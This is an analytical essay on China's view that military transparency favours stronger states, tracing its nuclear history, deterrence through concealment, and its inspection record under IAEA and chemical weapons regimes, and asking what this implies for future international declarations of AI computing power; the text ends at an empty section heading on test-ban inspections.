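# China's view that transparency favors the stronger party, and what it implies for declaring AI compute

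## The argument, and what a compute declaration is

Many Chinese arms-control scholars hold that openness about military capabilities helps strong states and endangers weak ones. The view developed around nuclear weapons. China exploded its first atomic bomb in 1964, still has far fewer warheads than the United States or Russia, and has long kept the number and location of its weapons secret. Foreign governments have criticized that secrecy for years, and Chinese scholars have replied that one standard of openness cannot fit forces of such different sizes.

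The argument may soon matter outside the nuclear field. Policy researchers have studied how states might report the computing power they use for artificial intelligence (AI) and check one another's reports, for example in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025). China would be the weaker party in any such arrangement. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. No government has yet proposed a treaty that would require such reports, so predictions of China's response have to rely on its conduct in other areas.

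### The claim and its parts

The argument is that when a weak state discloses its capabilities, it also shows an adversary what it lacks, and the adversary can plan around the gap. An adversary that knows how many missiles a small nuclear force has, and where they are, can work out how to destroy them. The United States risks much less by publishing its numbers, because its arsenal is too large for any enemy to eliminate, even with an exact count.

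An older anxiety about "technical lagging" underlies this argument. Li Bin, a professor of international relations at Tsinghua University in Beijing, used the term in *Chinese Thinking On Nuclear Weapons* (2015) to describe a widespread belief in China that a country without some important military technology invites attack, because others will see a window of opportunity. He traced the belief to the First Opium War, when Western powers invaded in 1839.

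The scholars worry about motives as well as exposure. They argue that strong states demand openness to put pressure on weak ones, which must either comply and expose themselves or refuse and look as if they have something to hide. Such demands are a regular part of nuclear diplomacy. At the May 2026 conference to review the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), the United States, Britain and France urged all five nuclear-weapon states recognized by the treaty to join talks that would "promote mutual transparency", the Arms Control Association reported in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*. A Chinese official at the conference dismissed attempts to shift the responsibility for disarmament onto other countries. An invitation like this can be a way to apply pressure or an ordinary diplomatic request, and outsiders can rarely tell which because the difference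 lies in intent.

The practical conclusion is that strong states should disclose first and disclose more.

Parts of this argument can be accepted without the rest. Disclosure might expose a weak state even when the other side asks in good faith. A government that feared exposure would take little comfort from its rival disclosing first, because that would do nothing to hide the government's own missiles. If fear of exposure drives Chinese secrecy, the United States may have little to offer that would end it. But if China's real complaint is about who discloses first and who discloses more, then it is bargaining, and concessions could change its position.

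China has published no doctrine under this name. Wu Riqiang, a former missile designer who teaches at Renmin University in Beijing, attributed the argument that transparency favors the stronger party to Chinese scholars "generally" in a chapter of Li and Zhao's *Understanding Chinese Nuclear Thinking* (2016). Some scholars who accept the argument still want China to disclose more. The government's language is similar but not identical. Its standing principle is "undiminished security for all", meaning that no transparency measure may leave any state less secure. This principle protects weak states from exposure, though it doesn't mention weakness. In *Implementation of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2026), China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs added that differences in the size of nuclear forces, among other things, lead to different levels of transparency, and that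 "inappropriate transparency" may undermine stability between nuclear powers.

Official statements give less consistent support to the idea that the stronger party should disclose first. A Chinese legislator told an international parliamentary conference in 1993 that the countries with the largest and most sophisticated arsenals had an obligation to take the lead in disclosing them. In May 2026, however, Chinese diplomats tied the special responsibility of the countries with the largest arsenals to disarmament. On transparency, they asked only for measures "on a voluntary and equal basis", in China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Statement by the Chinese Delegation at the Main Committee I* (2026). "Equal" seems inconsistent with the view that stronger countries owe more, though it may refer to the negotiators' standing rather than to how much each reveals.

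### Intentions, capabilities and checks

Transparency in this field means giving another state information about one's capabilities, intentions or policies, and opacity means withholding it. A state is transparent about its capabilities when it discloses details such as how many warheads it has, how far its missiles can reach and where they are based. It is transparent about its intentions when it explains what the weapons are for and when it would use them.

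Chinese thinking has traditionally put intentions first, as Li noted. China's State Council Information Office took the same view in *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), ranking openness about intentions and policies as the most useful kind in present conditions. It gave as a leading example China's policy of no first use, a promise never to be the first to use nuclear weapons. China made the promise in 1964 and says it holds at any time and under any circumstances.

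Western analysts tend to value transparency about capabilities over transparency about intentions, because armed forces take years to change while a government can change its mind quickly. China's pledge, for example, is clear, but no inspection could confirm that China would keep it in a war. The Arms Control Association, in *China Signals Continuity in Nuclear Policy Paper* (2025), judged the 2025 paper the most definitive Chinese statement on nuclear weapons in some 20 years, but found that it gave only a limited glimpse of the reasons for China's current build-up. Rust (2025), in *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control*, a commentary for the Union of Concerned Scientists, thought that more detail was never likely.

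China's reluctance to give figures has to do with retaliatory capability, the ability to strike back with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. A large arsenal secures this through numbers, while a small one may depend on the attacker not knowing how many weapons there are or where they are. If a military planner knows that a state has twenty missiles and exactly where they are, the planner can assign weapons to all of them. If the state may have thirty, the planner can no longer promise that it will be unable to retaliate. A no-first-use pledge makes the problem more pressing, because a state that keeps the pledge can use its nuclear weapons only after a nuclear attack.

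A declaration is a formal statement by a state of what it holds or does, made to another state or to an international body. Verification means checking that the declaration is true and complete. Completeness is harder to check, because inspectors can count what is in a declared building but would first have to find an undeclared one. Baker and colleagues make the same distinction for AI, between confirming the declared uses of computing power and ruling out undeclared ones. Verification methods include satellite photography and on-site inspections, in which foreign or international inspectors visit a declared or suspected facility.

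China submits declarations under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and by the end of 2024 it had received 701 on-site inspections, 508 of them at civilian industrial facilities, according to China's State Council Information Office. China therefore does not object to declarations or inspectors as such. On nuclear disarmament, its Ministry of Foreign Affairs supports verification but opposes any universal template for it and any measures worked out apart from a specific treaty. China might take the same position on AI, though this is an inference. If it did, it would want to see the terms of an agreement before discussing inspections.

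### Compute and how to count it

Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run AI models. It comes mainly from AI chips, which are specialized processors that perform many simple calculations at once. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* explains that developers use large fleets of these chips to do research, train new models and run finished models for customers. Running a finished model is called inference.

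The chips sit in data centers, large buildings with heavy power supplies and extensive cooling equipment. Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications and chip company, has one at Hohhot in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates its computing equipment at 170 megawatts and its cost at $6.4 billion, based on satellite images, a model of the cooling equipment, company disclosures and chip data. The analysts judged that one building had started operating because it looked structurally complete, cars were parked in front, and some of its cooling tower fans showed the colored smears that moving objects leave in satellite images.

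Chips are easier to count than most ingredients of AI because they are physical objects that have to be manufactured, sold, shipped and installed, while software can be copied almost for free. Chips designed by five companies (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei) account for the large majority of the world's AI computing capacity, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, so an analyst can start an estimate from those companies' sales. The results are still rough, with most of Epoch's 90% confidence intervals spanning a factor of about two. The evidence is worse for China. Federal Reserve staff (2026) treated their Chinese figures as lower bounds and left China out of a chart of planned construction because they had too little information.

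Chips also differ in power, so a bare count misleads. The usual remedy is the H100-equivalent, which expresses a mixed stock of chips as the number of Nvidia H100s with the same processing power. (The H100 was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024.) The formula is short:

H100-equivalents = number of chips × (peak operations per second of the chip ÷ peak operations per second of an H100)

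Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so one million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. For a building still under construction at Hohhot, Epoch AI projects what works out at about 76,000 Huawei chips supplying 37,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly half an H100 each. A declaration that listed only the number of chips would therefore make China's computing power look greater than it is. H100-equivalents are also imperfect, because they rely on the performance given in chip specifications, which can differ from performance in use.

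### Owning compute and using it

A compute declaration would be a state's formal statement of what AI computing power it holds or what it does with that power. A list of holdings would be very different from a list of uses.

The American developers OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. A register of owners would list nearly all of that under other companies' names. Google, by contrast, owns a very large stock but splits it between its own AI laboratory, its other products and outside customers, so the total does not show how much goes into its most advanced models. Only a declaration of use would show that, and it might also separate research and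 training from inference. OpenAI divided its compute roughly equally between these two categories in 2025.

US export controls limit the sale of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but they generally still allow Chinese customers to rent computing power in data centers abroad, as Epoch AI points out in its work on chip smuggling. A declaration of use would have to include that rented power, which a declaration of chips on Chinese soil would omit. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* leaves smuggled chips out of its figures for Chinese companies, and Beijing could hardly declare them without confirming to Washington that they had arrived.

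Two analysts at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated China's AI compute in different ways. One added up shipments, smuggled chips, domestic production and estimated access to Western clouds, and reached about 2.7 million H100-equivalents. The other estimated how much computing China's AI industry needs for its work and reached about 2.8 million. In *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, the second analyst warned that both estimates might be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out.

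If China declared what compute it owns, it would reveal capability, which it has guarded most closely in the nuclear field. Declaring how it uses that compute would reveal something closer to intentions, which Chinese officials say they would rather discuss, but a serious account would touch on models, data and code that companies keep secret. The nuclear record alone does not show which of the two China would find easier to declare.

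The nuclear argument might carry over to compute because China again has less of the capability in question, and a full account of its chips could show the United States where export controls are working and where China is getting around them. It might not carry over because secrecy helps a missile survive an attack, whereas hiding the number of chips in a data center doesn't protect it in this way if satellites can already see the building. China might refuse to declare its compute, or it might agree to in exchange for something it wants, such as relief from those controls.

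## 1955 to 1996: nuclear threats, test bans and the safety of hidden numbers

China's leaders decided to build nuclear weapons in January 1955, eighteen months after the Korean War ended. During the war the United States had threatened them with atomic bombs, and they had none of their own. Wu Riqiang, the former missile designer who ascribed the transparency argument to Chinese scholars generally and is now at Tsinghua University, traced the decision to those threats in *Why Isn't China Interested in Nuclear Risk Reduction?* (2025). He traced China's distrust of arms control to the decades that followed.

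The United States made further nuclear threats in the Taiwan Strait crises of 1954–55 and 1958, when Chinese forces shelled islands held by the rival government on Taiwan. By the second crisis China had already decided to build a bomb, but it did not yet have one and could not have answered a nuclear attack in kind. After its first test, in October 1964, China presented the bomb as a response to American "nuclear blackmail and nuclear threats".

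Governments usually say that someone else made their new weapons necessary, but China's memory of American threats does seem to have lasted. A commentary in The Japan Times (2024) said the moments when the United States threatened China and China could not respond were burned into the country's "collective consciousness". The writer had spoken to a young Chinese security specialist who was surprised by how much Chinese participants at a recent meeting cared about whether their weapons would survive an attack.

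American officials could describe some of these threats as deterrence, meant only to stop China from attacking. But according to Li and Zhao's volume, Chinese analysts tend to think that in most cases deterrence can't be told apart from compellence, a threat meant to make a state act.

### Two test bans

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union negotiated the first major nuclear treaty, the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, before China had a bomb. It banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water but left underground tests legal. According to *Certainty of Uncertainty* (Wu, 2013), the three powers tried to bring China in to keep it from developing nuclear weapons. Beijing refused and called the treaty a fraud. Wu also recounts that China set off its first nuclear device on a tower and dropped its second from a bomber, so the treaty would have forbidden both tests.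 The three sponsors had already tested in the atmosphere for years and could continue underground.

Radioactive fallout gave the superpowers a reason unrelated to China for the test ban. But later proposals to limit testing strengthened a Chinese belief that the superpowers would finish their own tests and then write rules for everyone else.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which bans all nuclear explosions, fitted that belief. By then the United States had carried out 1,050 tests and China 45. Wu argued that the treaty locked China's program at a low technical level, particularly in warhead reliability and new warhead designs. The ban also ended a practice, described in Li and Zhao's volume, of developing a military technology to master it and avoid falling behind, without necessarily deploying it.

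China still signed the 1996 test ban treaty and accepted its provisions for on-site inspection, less than two months after its last nuclear test. The ban also stopped the United States from adding to its lead in tests, which China, having held 45, might reasonably have wanted. Its signature shows that China would accept a freeze that left it behind in tests, at least once it had finished the ones it most wanted.

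Test bans limit what a state may do, and a state can obey one while revealing very little about its weapons. China's experience with these bans helps explain why it distrusts arms control treaties, but not why it hid its missiles, which has more to do with how a small nuclear force deters an attack.

### Deterrence through doubt

According to Blair (2005), Mao Zedong, who led China until 1976, concluded that a handful of reliably delivered bombs would deter either superpower, and that a larger program would start an expensive and dangerous arms race. Reliable delivery was difficult. Marshal Nie Rongzhen, who oversaw the bomb and missile programs, said their purpose was to give China "the rudimentary means of counter strike" after a nuclear attack. Wu took "rudimentary" to mean that Nie expected retaliation to be possible rather than certain.

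Wu's 2013 article is about how such a force could deter anyone. Its central idea is first-strike uncertainty, an attacker's doubt that it could destroy all of an opponent's nuclear weapons in a first strike. Wu defined it as the probability that the attacker would suffer nuclear retaliation. For China, this probability started just above zero after the 1964 test and rose as the force improved. At 100%, a state has "assured retaliation", meaning some of its weapons would survive even a surprise attack that caught them at normal readiness, and would strike back.

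Earlier writers had taken more extreme positions. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued that the United States could disarm China, which Wu thought assumed perfect American intelligence. Avery Goldstein argued that uncertainty was enough to deter. Wu agreed that uncertainty helps but objected that it might be too small to matter. To judge how much is enough, Wu looked for the dates when Chinese and foreign leaders changed their minds about whether China could retaliate, and did not expect to find an exact probability.

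Some of the doubt comes from secrecy about numbers (quantitative ambiguity) and locations (geographical ambiguity). An attacker may also know where a missile is but be unable to hit it because it is deep underground or between two mountains. Mobile missiles may have moved. Concealment also has a psychological effect, because even an attacker that has found every missile can't be sure it has.

China followed this logic in practice. The army camouflaged its silos, the vertical shafts from which some missiles are launched. It kept mobile missiles in underground facilities in peacetime and planned to send them to hidden sites if an attack seemed likely. Crews on the move stopped and covered their launchers when a foreign satellite was due overhead.

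The system had weak points that hiding the missiles could not fix. The DF-21, a mobile missile, had a launch unit of six vehicles, which made it easier to spot. Missiles could be fired only from sites that the army had surveyed beforehand, so an attacker could prevent a launch by destroying all the sites, without finding the missiles. China also stored most of its warheads away from the missiles in peacetime. This reduced the risk of an accidental or unauthorized launch, but meant that retaliation depended on having enough warning to put the two together.

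### The crisis of 1969

By 1969 China had been a nuclear power for five years and was in a border conflict with the Soviet Union, its former ally. Its deployed nuclear force was two medium-range bombers and a small number of DF-2 missiles. The improved DF-2 had a range of 1,250 kilometers, enough to reach several cities in the Soviet Far East. Its propellant could not be stored in the missile, so crews had to launch within hours of fueling. The bombers could in theory reach Moscow on a one-way flight, if they got past Soviet air defenses.

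Soviet leaders seriously considered a nuclear attack on China. Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who later defected, wrote that the defense minister called for unrestricted use of nuclear weapons to get rid of the "Chinese threat". On August 18 a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked how the United States would react to a strike on China's nuclear facilities. Later that month American intelligence saw the Soviet air force in the Far East stop flying, which is often a sign of a coming attack because it allows all aircraft to be made ready at once. Most of China's top leaders left Beijing. In October Marshal Lin Biao put the armed forces on alert, including the nuclear missile force. According to Wu, this is the only time the missile force has been on alert.

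The attack never came, and Wu credited "people's war", the Chinese strategy of wearing down an invader through a long guerrilla struggle. A Soviet marshal told Shevchenko in 1970 that even a limited strike would lead to endless guerrilla warfare. Vitaly Shlykov, a former Soviet intelligence officer, recalled that the Soviets did not fear China's nuclear potential at the time. Chinese leaders don't seem to have relied on it to deter an attack. When Premier Zhou Enlai met his Soviet counterpart in September 1969, he said China would resist "to the end" and did not mention nuclear retaliation.

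Some writers have credited the Chinese bomb with preventing an attack, a claim that *Issues in Sino-US Nuclear Relations* (2013) rejects as inaccurate. The evidence on Soviet thinking is thin. It comes largely from a defector's memoir and a retired officer's recollections, and it cannot rule out that a few Chinese missiles made Moscow slightly more cautious. But the missiles clearly did not prevent the nuclear threats, which the Soviet Union made even though it could not have been certain of destroying every Chinese weapon. Some uncertainty was therefore not enough to deter the threats, and secrecy could not make up for weapons that an adversary did not take seriously.

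### When each side came to believe in retaliation

The United States held a similar view of the Chinese force. In August 1971 Henry Kissinger, then national security adviser, told colleagues that the United States could not disarm the Soviet Union but had some ability to disarm China.

This changed with the DF-3, which China began to deploy in 1971. It had a range of 2,650 kilometers, used storable propellant, and needed no fixed launch facility. It was still a poor weapon by superpower standards, since crews needed at least four hours to prepare a launch, and China had deployed only about 25 by the middle of the decade. Yet US intelligence judged in 1974 that concealment, mobility and hardening (protection against blast) gave China "a modest but credible nuclear retaliatory capability against the USSR". Wu found no internal Soviet estimates but cited a Russian military scholar who also dated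 a substantial Chinese force to 1974.

Wu concluded from this that the threshold for deterring a nuclear attack is "surprisingly low". A state needs missiles that can reach something the attacker values, and needs to move and hide them.

That conclusion is less certain for the United States, because the 1974 estimate was about retaliation against the Soviet Union. It shows what American analysts thought would deter Moscow, and deterring Washington may have taken more. The DF-3 could reach US bases as far away as the Philippines but not the United States itself. The first Chinese missile that could, the DF-5, entered service in 1981, and China had only four of them by 1992.

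Chinese leaders took about ten years longer to gain confidence in their own missile force, because they knew more about its problems. The Cultural Revolution, Mao's political campaign of 1966 to 1976, had thrown the missile industry and the force into disorder, and Zhou warned the force against becoming an "empty shell". Until the campaign ended, missile units relied on technicians from industry or the test bases to launch a missile. The units held their first independent launch exercise in March 1977, with one regiment and an old type of missile. Each year, when experienced soldiers left, the force could not operate its missiles for about six months. It solved this problem only in the early 1980s.

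The force took up combat duty in 1984. Two years later, General Zhang Aiping said China could strike back, although its weapons were few and of poor quality. By then China had about 110 DF-3s, eight longer-range DF-4s and two DF-5s.

Wu attributed the ten-year gap to worst-case thinking. Foreign analysts could find evidence that China had deployed a missile, but they could rarely tell whether its crew knew how to fire it, so they assumed every deployed missile worked. A full and honest Chinese declaration in 1974 would have shown Moscow that very few regiments could launch without help. This is strong historical support for the claim that openness endangers the weaker side. But the secret here was the crews' incompetence, which is different from the number of missiles or their location.

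### An illustrative calculation

A simple model shows when hiding numbers helps. Suppose that a state has N nuclear weapons and that an attack destroys each of them with probability q, independently of the others. The chance that none survives is then

q × q × … × q (N times), or q^N

In this example, q is 0.9, so each weapon has a one-in-ten chance of surviving. The attacker thinks N is equally likely to be 20, 40 or 60 weapons. These figures don't describe any real force. The table also gives results for q = 0.99, which might apply if the attacker learned where the weapons were.

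| Number of weapons | Chance that none survives, locations hidden (q = 0.9) | Chance that none survives, locations disclosed (q = 0.99) |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown to the attacker (20, 40 or 60) | 4.6% | 68% |
| 20, declared | 12% | 82% |
| 40, declared | 1.5% | 67% |
| 60, declared | 0.2% | 55% |

When a state hides the locations of its weapons, an attacker that has to guess their number estimates a 4.6% chance of complete success. If the state declares 20 weapons, the estimate rises to about 12%. If it declares 60, the estimate falls to about 0.2%. Disclosure thus hurts a state that is weaker than its adversary believes and helps one that is stronger.

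The dividing line is below the average guess of 40. Even a state with 30 weapons would benefit from declaring them, because the attacker's hope rests mostly on the possibility that there are only 20. This creates a problem for a state that does have 20, because if every state with more weapons declared them, an adversary would take silence as a sign of weakness. Silence protects a weak state best when stronger states also keep silent, or when the state has kept silent for so long, whether strong or weak, that its silence reveals nothing.

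No sane government would attack given the chances in the first column. McGeorge Bundy, a former US national security adviser whom Wu quoted, thought an attacker would need a kill rate "very near 100 per cent" to be safe. Even if a state declares 20 weapons, there is still an 88% chance that at least one survives an attack.

Locations matter far more in this example. If disclosing them raises q to 0.99, the probability of losing all 20 weapons is about 82%. Even a state with 60 weapons then does much worse than a state with 20 hidden ones. A state would need about 210 weapons to bring the risk back down to 12% with q at 0.99. A government that believed these numbers might publish the size of its arsenal without much worry, but it would keep the locations secret.

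However, the two secrets are hard to keep apart. An adversary has little reason to believe a declared number that it cannot check, and inspectors who check it will want to see the weapons. A declared number also helps an attacker search for them. An attacker that has found 20 missiles can stop looking if a credible declaration puts the total at 20, but without one it doesn't know whether there is a twenty-first. The formula leaves out this effect because it keeps q the same whatever the attacker knows about N.

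Outsiders can also estimate numbers. When some analysts suggested that China had thousands of warheads, Wu worked from estimates of its nuclear material, 1.8 tons of plutonium and 16 tons of highly enriched uranium. At 4 kilograms of plutonium and 25 of uranium per warhead, the plutonium would be enough for 450 warheads and the uranium for 640. After setting aside a reserve of material, Wu arrived at 200 to 300 warheads, which is still a wide range but rules out thousands.

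The assumption of independence leaves out the most dangerous possibility, a single failure that disables the whole force. It doesn't matter how well each missile is hidden if the attacker has found all the surveyed launch sites, or strikes without warning while the warheads are in storage. If there is a one-in-ten chance of such a failure, the chance of losing all 60 weapons is at least 10%, about fifty times what the formula gives. Extra weapons do little to reduce that risk, and secrecy helps only if it also covers the launch sites and warhead stores. The formula also covers only survival, and a surviving missile still has to launch, work properly and get past any defenses.

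### More detailed models

In *Living with Uncertainty*, Wu (2020) built a fuller model of a nuclear exchange and applied it to a Soviet attack on China in 1984 and American attacks in 2000 and 2010. In all three cases, China's ability to retaliate was "far from assured". It was especially weak in 2000, before China had solid-fuel long-range missiles that could travel by road. Since no one attacked China in those years, Wu concluded that China needs very little to feel that it can deter an attack. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because the United States may not have wanted to attack in 2000 or 2010, whatever its chances of success.

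A model like this depends on guesses, such as how often satellites would spot a launcher. *The Case For Campaign Analysis* (2021) replicated and extended Wu's work to show how researchers can handle such guesses by giving each input a range of values and carrying the uncertainty through to the result.

*Is the Hunt Back On?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, reruns Wu's model for China's forces in 2025 and for a larger force that China might have in 2035. The results support the point about locations. Researchers outside government have found China's new missile silos in commercial satellite images, so the analysis treats the silos as known targets. None of the 2025 silos is expected to survive an accurate American nuclear strike. In 2035, even with its new silo fields fully loaded, China could expect to keep no more than two or three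 of the missiles in them.

Mobile missiles survive better in the model, but only if they leave their bases. In peacetime most sit in known garrisons and would be lost. On high alert, a larger force in the 2030s might still have up to 22 launchers with fewer than 30 working warheads, assuming American surveillance keeps improving.

There is little wartime evidence on how well mobile missiles survive. In the 1991 Gulf War, coalition forces carried out 1,460 strikes against Iraq's Scud missiles without a confirmed kill of a mobile launcher. Wu cautioned against taking comfort in this, since the United States watches China's missiles much more closely than it watched Iraq's. In 2025 Israel said it had destroyed 120 Iranian launchers, a third of Iran's prewar force, after years of intelligence work. CSIS still judged that disarming China would be very difficult, partly because the United States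 would use up too many of the warheads it needs to deter Russia.

### Why other nuclear powers could be more open

The United States and the Soviet Union spied on each other throughout the Cold War but came to exchange detailed information. Under START I, their 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, each gave the other the numbers and locations of its forces, including geographic coordinates and site diagrams. They also agreed not to hide weapons from each other's satellites in ways that would hamper verification.

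They could afford this because they had other ways to make retaliation certain. Wu listed four:

- building so many weapons that some will survive
- keeping at least one very quiet missile submarine at sea at all times
- holding silo-based missiles ready to launch on warning of an attack, at the risk of a false alarm
- keeping land-based mobile missiles constantly and randomly on the move, which is very hard in practice

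The superpowers had large arsenals, quiet submarines and missiles on alert. Rethink Priorities' more recent *Would US and Russian nuclear forces survive a first strike* estimates that roughly 990 to 1,500 American warheads and 450 to 1,240 Russian ones would survive a surprise attack. Exchanging data also helped both governments, because each feared that the other might strike first out of fear of being struck, and information could calm that fear.

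Britain and France are a better comparison for China, because their arsenals are also small. Both have relied mainly on submarines, each keeping at least one on patrol at all times. In 2008 France said that it would have fewer than 300 warheads, and in 2010 Britain gave a ceiling of 225. Neither announcement helped an enemy find a submarine. By the calculation above, one submarine with a 5% chance of being destroyed is a safer deterrent than 20 missiles that each have a 90% chance. Even so, Britain stopped publishing figures for its operational stockpile in 2021.

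China had none of the four options in the period Wu studied, which left secrecy as its cheapest protection. Its arsenal was small, its first missile submarine was noisy and reportedly never went on a deterrent patrol, and its land-based missiles were neither on alert nor constantly moving.

China chose some of this weakness. It could have put its missiles on alert with their warheads attached, but its leaders decided that political control of the weapons mattered more. Wu took this as evidence that they regarded uncertain retaliation as good enough. Fravel and Medeiros (2010) argued instead, in *China's Search for Assured Retaliation*, that China had wanted assured retaliation all along and that political and organizational obstacles held it back.

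The disagreement affects what to expect of China as it grows stronger. Secrecy was a lasting part of its strategy if its leaders were content with uncertainty, but may have been a stopgap if they wanted assurance. In the second case, they should need less secrecy as their forces become harder to destroy, though better American weapons could cancel that improvement. Cunningham and Fravel (2015) warned in *Assuring Assured Retaliation* that such advances could push China to expand its arsenal or to adopt a riskier strategy, such as launching on warning.

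## 1984 to 2010: where China accepted declarations and inspectors

While China was hiding its missiles, it also let foreigners into civilian nuclear plants, chemical factories and even its nuclear weapons laboratories. It was much weaker militarily than the United States throughout, so weakness alone can't explain when it chose secrecy. What it disclosed and what it got in return varied widely from case to case.

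### Civilian nuclear sites

China joined the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) on January 1, 1984, according to the agency's treaty records. The IAEA checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. *China on Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Strategic Stability* (Gallagher, 2019) attributes China's membership to trade. China had begun negotiating a nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States in 1981, and the talks required it to disclose some nuclear information. Once it joined the IAEA, it had to report sensitive information about its nuclear exports.

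In September 1985 a Chinese delegate told the International Atomic Energy Agency's annual conference that China would voluntarily place some of its civilian installations under safeguards, the agency's system of accounting for nuclear material and inspecting the sites that hold it. The offer surprised the other delegates, according to the Los Angeles Times' *China, in Surprise Move, to Open Some Atomic Plants for Inspection*. The other four recognized nuclear-weapon states had already made similar offers.

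China signed the resulting agreement on September 20, 1988, and it took effect a year later. The text, which the agency published in French as the IAEA's *Accord du 20 septembre 1988 entre la République populaire de Chine* (1989), left China firmly in control:

- China lists the civilian sites that are open to safeguards, and can add or remove sites as it sees fit. The agency chooses from the list.
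- China can withdraw nuclear material from an inspected site by notifying the agency, and safeguards on that material then end.
- The agency needs China's consent for each inspector it appoints.
- If China considers design information especially sensitive, inspectors have to read it in China and leave it there.
- The agency may not pass what it learns to any other state. It may publish summary information only if China agrees.
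- Either side can end the agreement with six months' notice.

Under these terms, inspectors can confirm that material stays where China said it would, unless China decides to move it. They learn nothing about warheads. A state that joins the NPT without nuclear weapons has to accept safeguards on all its nuclear material, so the unequal duties favored China, which had roughly the same privileges as the other four nuclear-weapon states.

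China widened its reporting over time. In 1991 it decided to inform the IAEA of its imports and exports of nuclear material (IAEA, 1991). In December 1998 it signed an Additional Protocol, which expands the information a state gives the agency. The protocol took effect on March 28, 2002, and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs claims in *International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) Safeguards* (2010) that China was the first nuclear-weapon state to complete the domestic procedures for it.

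China's clearest gain was access to foreign nuclear technology. The United States would not fully carry out the cooperation agreement it signed with China in 1985 until China joined the NPT, and China's nuclear industry was eager for China to join. But China did not do so until 1992, and Gallagher argued that trade alone would not have been enough. By 1992, Washington and Moscow had agreed to eliminate their intermediate-range missiles, signed a treaty cutting their long-range weapons, and promised to bring home the shorter-range nuclear weapons they kept abroad. China thus joined after the stronger powers had acted first, as its diplomats had long said they should. However, the superpowers made those cuts for their own reasons, not to win China's signature.

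The safeguards agreement is still in force, although China later stopped a separate series of voluntary reports on its civilian plutonium.

### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention requires much more of its members. It bans chemical weapons, and states must declare any they have. It also opens ordinary chemical plants to inspection, because many industrial chemicals can be used to make weapons. China signed it in January 1993, the day it opened for signature, and ratified it on April 25, 1997, four days before it took effect, according to *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. China sends its declarations to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, which sends the inspectors.

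China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Report on the Implementation of the Chemical Weapons Convention in China* (2023) gives the fullest account of what China declares. The declaration for 2022 listed 1,450 plant sites, of which 1,390 were large enough for the OPCW to inspect, about 28% of all such sites in the world. China also declares its program for protection against chemical weapons every year, and it declares one small facility that handles the most dangerous chemicals on the treaty's lists. That facility belongs to the Institute of Chemical Defence, part of the Chinese Academy of Military Sciences, so inspections are not limited to civilian sites. The OPCW (2025) confirmed that 21 of the 24 states with facilities of this type, including China, filed their plans for 2026 on time.

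By April 2023, China had received 621 inspections, which the ministry divided into 475 of chemical facilities and 146 concerning chemical weapons that Japan abandoned in China during the Second World War. In *Statement by H.E. Ambassador Shen Bo, Head of the Chinese Delegation*, Shen (2026) told the OPCW's executive council that China had received more than 540 facility inspections by March 2026, with no outstanding issues from any of them.

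These totals are large, but they are spread over a huge industry. The 475 inspections took place over 26 years, or about 18 a year. At that rate, inspectors would need roughly 76 years to visit each of the 1,390 sites once, though in practice they visit some types of plant much more often than others. The two categories account for all 621 visits, so none was a challenge inspection, the treaty's procedure for searching a suspected site at another member's request.

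The United States has doubted for years that China's declarations are complete. NTI's *China Chemical Overview* reports that in 2010 the State Department could not confirm that China had fully declared its past production of chemical weapons, what it did with them, or transfers to another country. Later reports turned to Chinese research on drugs and toxins that might have military uses. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns* describes one that reached no conclusion about compliance. By April 2025 the department thought China appeared to be violating the convention, The Washington Times (2025) reported. Hundreds of clean inspections of declared plants can't settle this dispute, because it concerns undeclared work.

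Every member has the same duties, but the burden is heaviest on countries with many plants. In its 2023 report, China asked the OPCW not to add to that burden and to spread inspections more evenly around the world. A complete ban also avoids the exposure that worries China in the nuclear field. Since no member may keep chemical weapons, an honest declaration can't reveal that China has fewer than its rivals.

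China had an unusual reason to want this treaty, which requires a state that abandoned chemical weapons in another country to pay for destroying them and to supply the experts and equipment. China has found abandoned Japanese chemical weapons at more than 120 places in 18 provinces, regions and municipalities, and its State Council Information Office says they have poisoned more than 2,000 people since the war. China filed its first declaration on these weapons in May 1997, within about a month of the treaty taking effect. Nearly a quarter of the inspections it had received by 2023 were checks on this cleanup, which it wanted, and Shen has asked the OPCW for more monitoring of this kind.

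Japan has not finished destroying the chemical weapons it abandoned in China. It had destroyed 65,903 items by the end of March 2023, but it has missed four deadlines, and the current plan runs to 2027. Its spending on the work fell by 6.8% in 2025, according to Xinhua's *China urges Japan to speed up disposal of abandoned chemical weapons* (2025). China has still kept filing declarations and receiving inspectors. It had another reason to stay in the treaty, because members may not exchange some of the listed chemicals with non-members, and China now has the world's largest chemical industry.

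China objected when the OPCW took on new powers. For five years from 2018, it voted against the organization's budget, which included money for identifying who had used chemical weapons in Syria. China argued that the convention gives the OPCW no authority to assign blame. China still pays its share of the budget, which is more than 20% of the total according to the Chinese delegation to the OPCW (2025).

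### Inspections under the test ban

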